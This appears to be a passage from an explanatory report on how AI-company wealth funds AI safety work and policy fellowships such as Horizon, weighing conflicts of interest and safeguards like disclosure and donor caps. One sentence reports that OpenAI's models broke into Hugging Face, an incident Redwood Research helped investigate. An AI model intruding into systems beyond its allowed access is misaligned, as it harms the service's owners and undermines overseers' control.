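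Policies differ in how much they favour Anthropic. Biden's order imposed reporting duties on Anthropic but not on smaller developers. A licensing system would also cost Anthropic money, though it might keep competitors out. Export controls on chips help the company more clearly because they hold back Chinese rivals. Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep them. Sacks similarly argues that proposed limits on Chinese AI models would mainly serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

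The conflict-of-interest charge is strongest on export controls, where the Washington Examiner found the most evidence of fellows at work. But many national-security hawks who own no AI shares want the same controls, so a benefit to Anthropic doesn't prove why anyone supports them.

Future funding could depend much more heavily on AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give about $37 billion annually, equal to 6% of the $617.2 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. Fortune (2026) cites a lower estimate of the new wealth, about $300 billion. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, but these figures are still projections about what thousands of people will do with shares they can't yet sell.

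Nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety. If the share were 5%, an invented figure, the yearly amount would be:

0.05 × 0.10 × $370 billion = $1.85 billion

That is about as much as all the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give in 2026. Most of the money now comes from a fortune made at Facebook. In this illustration, AI shares would fund at least half the field, and a 50% fall in their price would remove more than $900 million a year.

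Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, for example, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the November before it helped OpenAI investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. If future grants came from OpenAI and Anthropic shareholders, evaluators would depend on people who could lose money from an alarming finding.

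Berger answers that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no idea how much Anthropic's staff will give, because they are separate individuals. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives. Donors could reduce the conflict of interest by selling their Anthropic shares soon after a listing and investing the money elsewhere, though they would have less to give if the shares kept rising.

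### Experts who want faster AI

Some supporters of regulation worry about the opposite, that technical experts will help the industry. Many people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them. They may have friends and shares there and hope to return. Forlini notes that many effective altruists have joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe in AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

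Safety-minded donors have helped speed up AI at least once. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million. The donation brought no shares, but it supported a company that later started the commercial race with ChatGPT.

A fellow could do something similar on a smaller scale by helping an agency adopt AI faster or persuading a senator that a proposed audit is pointless. Some Horizon fellows have published essays against overly burdensome regulation. They may be right, and the donor is paying partly for experts who can recognise a useless rule. Still, a donor who wants slower development should expect some of the people it funds to push the other way. Horizon could survey its fellows anonymously about regulation before and after their placements, which would cost almost nothing and show whether government work tends to change their minds.

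### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it would fix | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing every fellow's host and donors | Suspicion that someone is hiding the money | Opponents get a list of names, and some donors may leave |
| Ethics review by the host office | Fellows working on decisions that affect their funder's finances or their own | Staff time, and limits on what the fellow can do |
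| Placing fellows with both parties | The appearance of serving one party | Some fellows will help politicians whom the donor opposes |
| A cap on each donor's share of the budget | Dependence on one fortune | More fundraising and slower growth |
| Public salaries | Donors paying people who work on legislation | About $5 million a year for a class of 35 |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The Schaeffer Institute at the University of Southern California, which runs a fellowship in government service, lists the programme's supporters in an annual report. Disclosure does help critics, and Cruz drew on public web pages for much of his letter. But a tie looks worse when it comes out years later through a freedom-of-information request, as happened when the Washington Examiner obtained Buchanan's employment papers and reported on them about five years after he joined the White House.

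It is hard to decide how strict ethics review should be. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. By that standard, a fellow paid by Coefficient Giving couldn't work on AI at all. A narrower rule could bar fellows from decisions about single companies, such as Anthropic's supply-chain label, but let them work on general laws. That rule would still allow work on export controls, where the conflict is most plausible.

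Horizon already places people with both parties, so some Republican offices have worked with its fellows and can judge them for themselves. That didn't protect it from the 2026 campaign, which targeted the movement and its donors. Recruiting for Republican offices will be harder if most applicants come from a movement that leans left.

Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. TechCongress caps each donor's share of its budget at 20%, and under that rule Horizon would have needed a total budget of at least $59 million to accept the full amount. The new AI wealth could also make such a cap meaningless, because a hundred Anthropic employees would count as a hundred donors even though all of them would lose money if the company's share price fell. A better rule would treat everyone whose wealth comes mainly from one company as a single donor.

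Public salaries would break the direct link between donor and fellow. At Horizon's ordinary rate of $147,000 a year with benefits, 35 fellows would cost the government about $5.1 million, roughly half of CAISI's $10 million allocation. The fellows would depend on the administration in power, as fellows at USAID did. Government institutes also already struggle to keep technical staff, according to Berger. Critics attacked Buchanan even though the government had reimbursed his salary, because they cared more about where he had come from than about who paid him.
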